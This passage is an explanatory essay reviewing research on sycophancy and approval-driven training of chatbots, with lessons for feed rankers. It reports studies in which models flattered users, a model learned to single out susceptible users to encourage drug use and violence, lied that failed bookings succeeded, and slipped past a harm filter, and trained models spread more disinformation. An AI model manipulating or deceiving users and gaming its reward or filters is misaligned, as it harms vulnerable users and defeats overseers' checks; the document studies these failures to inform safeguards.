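Approval rewards can't be the only source of sycophancy, because models show some of it before they receive any feedback. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from successive stages of training. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and added claims such as "I think the answer is B."

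The base models, which had learned only to predict text, all deferred to such claims already, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later version gave up its answers more often than its base model did, even versions that had trained only on example answers and hadn't yet reached the preference stage.

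Yao and colleagues also explain why counting changed answers can mislead. Suppose a user's claim quadruples the odds of the suggested answer. A model that favored its own answer by 2 to 1 switches, while one that favored its own answer by 8 to 1 still favors it by 2 to 1 and doesn't switch, although the claim influenced both equally. Later training makes models favor their own answers more strongly, so a developer might see fewer changed answers and wrongly conclude that users' claims influence the model less.

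The models in this study are much smaller than leading commercial chatbots, so the proportions may differ there. Still, removing an approval reward would probably leave some deference.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a Meta experiment that varied the weight given to user approval, which OpenAI's accounts don't describe doing. The experiment used the heart reactions that people can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then used its predictions as a reward alongside helpfulness and safety, whose weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

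| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | — | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The heart rates come from a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version. Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means only about 28 more per 100,000 messages, which is a poor trade for a 16% lower helpfulness score. The 9.7% increase is imprecise, with a plausible range from about 1% to 19%.

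People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training evidently reinforced goodbyes. The version with the highest weight sometimes responded with repeated goodbyes to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts produced about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The formula for a combined reward doesn't show that Han and colleagues used a separate set of prompts for each reward. The helpfulness model didn't score responses to the prompts meant to earn hearts. A quality signal can therefore have most of the nominal weight and still not oppose approval where the two conflict. For example, on the prompts meant to earn hearts, a needless goodbye that scores 0.9 for hearts and 0.2 for helpfulness would beat a useful answer that scores 0.5 and 0.7. If both models had scored each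 response, with weights of 0.3 for hearts and 0.7 for helpfulness, the useful answer would have won by 0.64 to 0.41.

The experiment also gives some support for using hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predicted heart score correlated at 0.95 with the change in actual hearts. New users who gave more hearts were also somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. But that is a correlation, and it covers versions that Meta hadn't trained to earn hearts. Even if hearts predict satisfaction under those conditions, they may stop doing so once a chatbot is trained to earn them.

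### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when users approve of harmful responses. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and put it in four kinds of conversation:

- a therapy chat in which the user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft;
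- a booking service whose booking tool always fails, which the user can't see;
- a request for advice about trying something risky for the first time;
- a political question that reveals the user's opinion.

Other language models played the users and rated the responses from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They used about 130,000 different opening situations.

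Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The model encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of dangerous choices and endorsed extreme political views. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from background notes about their character. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. If every conversation with gameable users were harmful and no others were, the overall rate would be only 2%, so an average could easily hide the problem.

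The model could also identify susceptible users without notes. In one test, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to distinguish them by how the conversation continued. It gave harmful responses in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. In another test, the only visible difference was the user's favorite color, and the model learned to use that.

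Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that resemble adding a quality signal. The first was to mix general safety examples into each round of training. This helped little, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data, probably because they came from other conversations and so did little to counteract users' ratings in the therapy chats. The remedy did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought it had worked.

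The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This reduced harm in some settings but failed in two ways, which the team explains in a post with the same title as the paper. In the booking chats, the filter caught false claims of success, so the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy chats, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, and almost all of them by the end. But among the mild responses that passed, the slightly worse ones still got higher ratings, and the model began behaving much worse, in ways it had never trained on directly.

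These are simulations, and some details are unrealistic. Real booking tools usually work, and risky choices don't reliably turn out well. User ratings were also the only reward in the main experiments, which is an extreme case. The results are better evidence of what such training can produce than of how often commercial chatbots behave this way.

### Models trained to win an audience

Besides flattering people, a model can earn approval by making things up. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. They then trained the model on the version that most readers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

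The gains were modest. After training with the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat the original model's 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Deceptive sales pitches and populist rhetoric also increased for both models, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. The reward doesn't depend on whether a model follows such instructions, so training can weaken their effect.

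The pattern didn't always hold. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share with disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, income and similar traits instead of by short biographies, populism and deceptive pitches still increased on average, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly. Competition for approval can apparently make a model less honest, but the effect depends on the model and on what its audience likes.

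Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. That confirms the gain in appeal but doesn't show whether people would have noticed the false claims.

### Limits on approval

Developers can also set limits instead of choosing weights. Two papers from 2023 are the usual starting points. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximized helpfulness while keeping average harm below a set level. They used the same Lagrangian method that can enforce a quality floor in a feed. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues observed that each reward is a useful guide only up to a point, and set limits to keep training from pushing any reward past it. A ceiling like this suits user approval, because a chatbot that earns some heart reactions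 may be pleasant, but training too hard for them makes it say goodbye to people who are still talking.

A limit on average harm has the same weakness as a floor on average quality. If the limit is 3%, a model that gives harmful advice to all of the susceptible 2% of users, and to nobody else, will pass.

One more recent proposal, from Han and colleagues, applies the limit more precisely by counting the heart reward only when a response also scores high on helpfulness. A needless goodbye would have earned no credit under this rule. Because both models judge the same response, a good average can't make up for an unhelpful one. The rule still relies on a helpfulness model that can make mistakes, and training will tend to find responses that this model overrates.

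Shapira and colleagues limit the behavior itself by requiring that training not increase agreement with false beliefs. They derive the smallest penalty on agreement that meets this requirement. In the invented example, agreement has a net advantage of 0.08, so a penalty of 0.08 would hold it at 20%. This method changes the rest of the model's behavior as little as possible. But training without the approval reward would have cut agreement to 13% or less, so "no worse than before" is a lenient standard. The developer also needs to know when a user's belief is false, because penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right.

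OpenAI's promise to block launches over behavior problems is also a limit, but it applies after training rather than during it. It can catch problems that no reward model measures, if someone is willing to act on a tester's impression even when the metrics look good.

### What carries over to feeds

A feed's launch test can fail the same way OpenAI's A/B test did. A ranker trained on clicks will tend to do well in a test that counts clicks, so the test needs at least one measure the ranker wasn't trained to improve. OpenAI's update is also another case in which changes passed separate tests but together weakened a quality signal. Because feeds are personalized, a platform should check for harm among the users most likely to suffer it, as well as in the average across all users.

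Other lessons apply less well to feeds. A feed with a fixed quality weight doesn't train its engagement model on the mixture of engagement and quality, so the chatbot results are little evidence that such a ranker will learn to evade the quality signal. They are more relevant to feeds that use reinforcement learning or tune their weights automatically. Mistakes are also easier to reverse in a chatbot. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, but restoring an old ranker doesn't undo the follows people added or the habits creators formed under the new one.

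The biggest difference between a ranker and a chatbot is that a ranker can't write its own posts, but this matters less when creators use language models. El and Zou trained their models on simulated readers, but a publisher could train one on a platform's real engagement figures. If the platform's quality score can be gamed, the publisher's model could learn to game it, much as a chatbot learns to satisfy an imperfect judge.
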